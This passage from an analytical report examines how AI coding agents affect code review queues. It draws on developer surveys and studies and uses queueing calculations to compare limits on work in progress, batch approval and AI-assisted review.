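By contrast, in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) followed 669 developers in 103 public repositories and found that reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive after agents arrived. But reviews changed in the same way among 228 developers in repositories without agents, so agents probably weren't the cause.

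### What reviewers say

Surveys measure delay less well than Jellyfish's records do, but they show how developers experience the review load. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large company and collected 2,590 survey responses there in July and August 2026. Of those asked, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI began writing code, and 22% said it had become easier. Nearly half said it had become more common for them to review less thoroughly than they wanted to, and 19% said it had become less common.

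The median respondent reviewed for six to ten hours a week. At eight hours a week and ten minutes per change, a reviewer can get through 48 changes a week, which the three agents in the running example produce in one working day. The 27-task calculation holds only if the reviewer does nothing else, and few developers at this company seem to work that way.

One interviewed developer's team had several interdependent pull requests open at once and couldn't tell what merging one of them would do. Another developer could produce five pull requests a day but was held back by responding to comments, rerunning builds and looking after each one until it merged.

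The LeadDev survey that Kerner reported had 377 respondents in the US and Europe, of whom 325 finished it. In the survey, 38% said review cycles had slowed since their organizations adopted AI tools, and 25% said they had sped up. The sponsor, the AI review vendor CodeRabbit, benefits when companies think review is a bottleneck. The answers are impressions that give little information about how long anyone waited, but they point in the same direction as Chen and Stratton's measurements.

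Newman and colleagues' sample is much larger, but it comes from one company where developers have unusually free access to AI. Only 9% of the people they invited gave usable answers, and overloaded reviewers may have been more eager than others to reply, or too busy to.

### AI reviewers

If human reviewers are the constraint, AI could review the code instead. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can already replace human inspection, citing SWE-bench, a test of fixing real bugs in public projects, where the best score rose from under 2% to over 70% by late 2025. Agents have improved further since. But fixing a described bug is different from judging whether a change is worth having, and Newman and colleagues found that human reviewers now concentrate on such questions of purpose and design.

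AI review hasn't yet removed the queue. In the November version of Chen and Stratton's paper, 79.1% of firms used AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing and approvals slowed. At Newman and colleagues' company, 82% of respondents had used AI to review code, and 68% said it made them faster. But those who used it found keeping up no easier, and if anything slightly harder, perhaps because busy reviewers are more likely to use AI.

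The overload formula gives another explanation. Suppose AI help cuts the average review from ten minutes to eight, so the reviewer can handle 7.5 changes an hour. If 5.75 changes arrive an hour, the delay drops from four hours to 34 minutes. If the team then starts 26% more work, 7.25 changes arrive an hour and the delay returns to four hours, even though each review is still faster than before.

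Letting some changes skip human review has a larger effect. If a third of the 5.75 changes an hour merge after only an automatic check, the delay for the rest falls to about 28 minutes, or to only about an hour if the skipped changes are the easy ones that took five minutes each, because the remaining ones take longer to review. CodeRabbit told Kerner that most of its low-risk changes ship without human review, and that it sends an engineer's changes back to human reviewers if they ship risky changes without asking. Many companies would struggle to copy this, since 68% of the survey's respondents said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny.

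### Limits on work in progress

A team can also cap the number of tasks in flight and start a new one only when the reviewer approves an old one. With the same reviewer, the same random variation and half an hour of agent work per task on average, queueing theory gives these results:

| Tasks allowed in flight | Changes approved per hour | Average time to approval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.8 | 20 minutes |
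| 6 | 5.7 | 33 minutes |
| 8 | 5.95 | 51 minutes |
| 27 | 6.0 | 4 hours |

Going from eight tasks to 27 adds less than 1% to output but makes every change wait nearly five times as long. If the reviewer is available all day, running 27 tasks is a bad choice.

A limit of eight also works well when the reviewer is away. If the reviewer is in meetings until 13:00, the agents finish eight changes by about 10:30 and stop. From 13:00 the reviewer approves one change every ten minutes. Each approval lets an agent start another task, which takes half an hour, so new changes arrive well before the reviewer runs out. By 17:00 the reviewer has approved 24 changes, as many as if 24 had been waiting at 13:00. The tasks started in the afternoon also begin from a newer main branch. However, somebody has to describe those tasks in advance, and if each one takes an agent several hours, the limit has to be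 higher to keep the reviewer busy.

Open-source projects have started to limit incoming work, though mainly to keep out strangers' pull requests. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, by Treude and Baltes (2026), reviews 50 documents about how projects and companies are responding to coding agents. Projects most often reported restricting who may contribute. GitHub now lets maintainers cap the number of open pull requests from people without write access, with exceptions for those they trust. The terminal program Ghostty closes pull requests from anyone a maintainer hasn't vouched for, because writing a change no longer takes enough effort to discourage poor ones. Treude and Baltes found no measurements of whether such limits improve review.

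### Approving in batches

Reviewing several changes in one sitting can reduce the average time each one takes. Suppose the reviewer spends three of the ten minutes remembering how a project works. If the reviewer reads four changes from the same project in a row, the average falls to 7.75 minutes, and 5.75 arrivals an hour take up 74% of the reviewer's time instead of 96%.

If a reviewer approves work once a day, dependent steps move very slowly unless the agent works ahead. Six steps take six days when each must wait for the previous one to be approved, but if the agent completes all six first, the reviewer can read them in an hour.

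The team can also replace the six approvals with one for the plan and one for the finished feature. The agent waits four hours for approval of the plan, works for three, and waits another four, for a total of 11 hours instead of 27. The reviewer sees no code until the end, so a mistake in the first step can ruin the work in all six.

### Choosing independent tasks

The argument for running agents in parallel depends on having enough independent tasks, and none of these studies measures how many there are. Most agent pull requests in public projects were open at the same time as another agent's, and some of those pairs conflicted, so tasks that look separate on a list may not be separate in the code. Small fixes in unrelated parts of a program are the safest tasks to run in parallel, and most teams have a backlog of them.

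Such fixes need the same reviewer's time as everything else. Suppose a team produces four important changes an hour, which wait half an hour each, and adds 1.75 small clean-ups an hour to keep its agents busy. If the reviewer takes everything in order of arrival, the important changes wait four hours. If the reviewer takes the important changes first, they wait about 39 minutes and the clean-ups wait nearly 12 hours. If one invalidating change occurs every ten hours, as assumed earlier, a clean-up that waits 12 hours has only a 30% chance of still being valid.

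Work that nobody has to merge, such as the research questions Willison gives his agents, fills the wait better because it doesn't add to the review queue.
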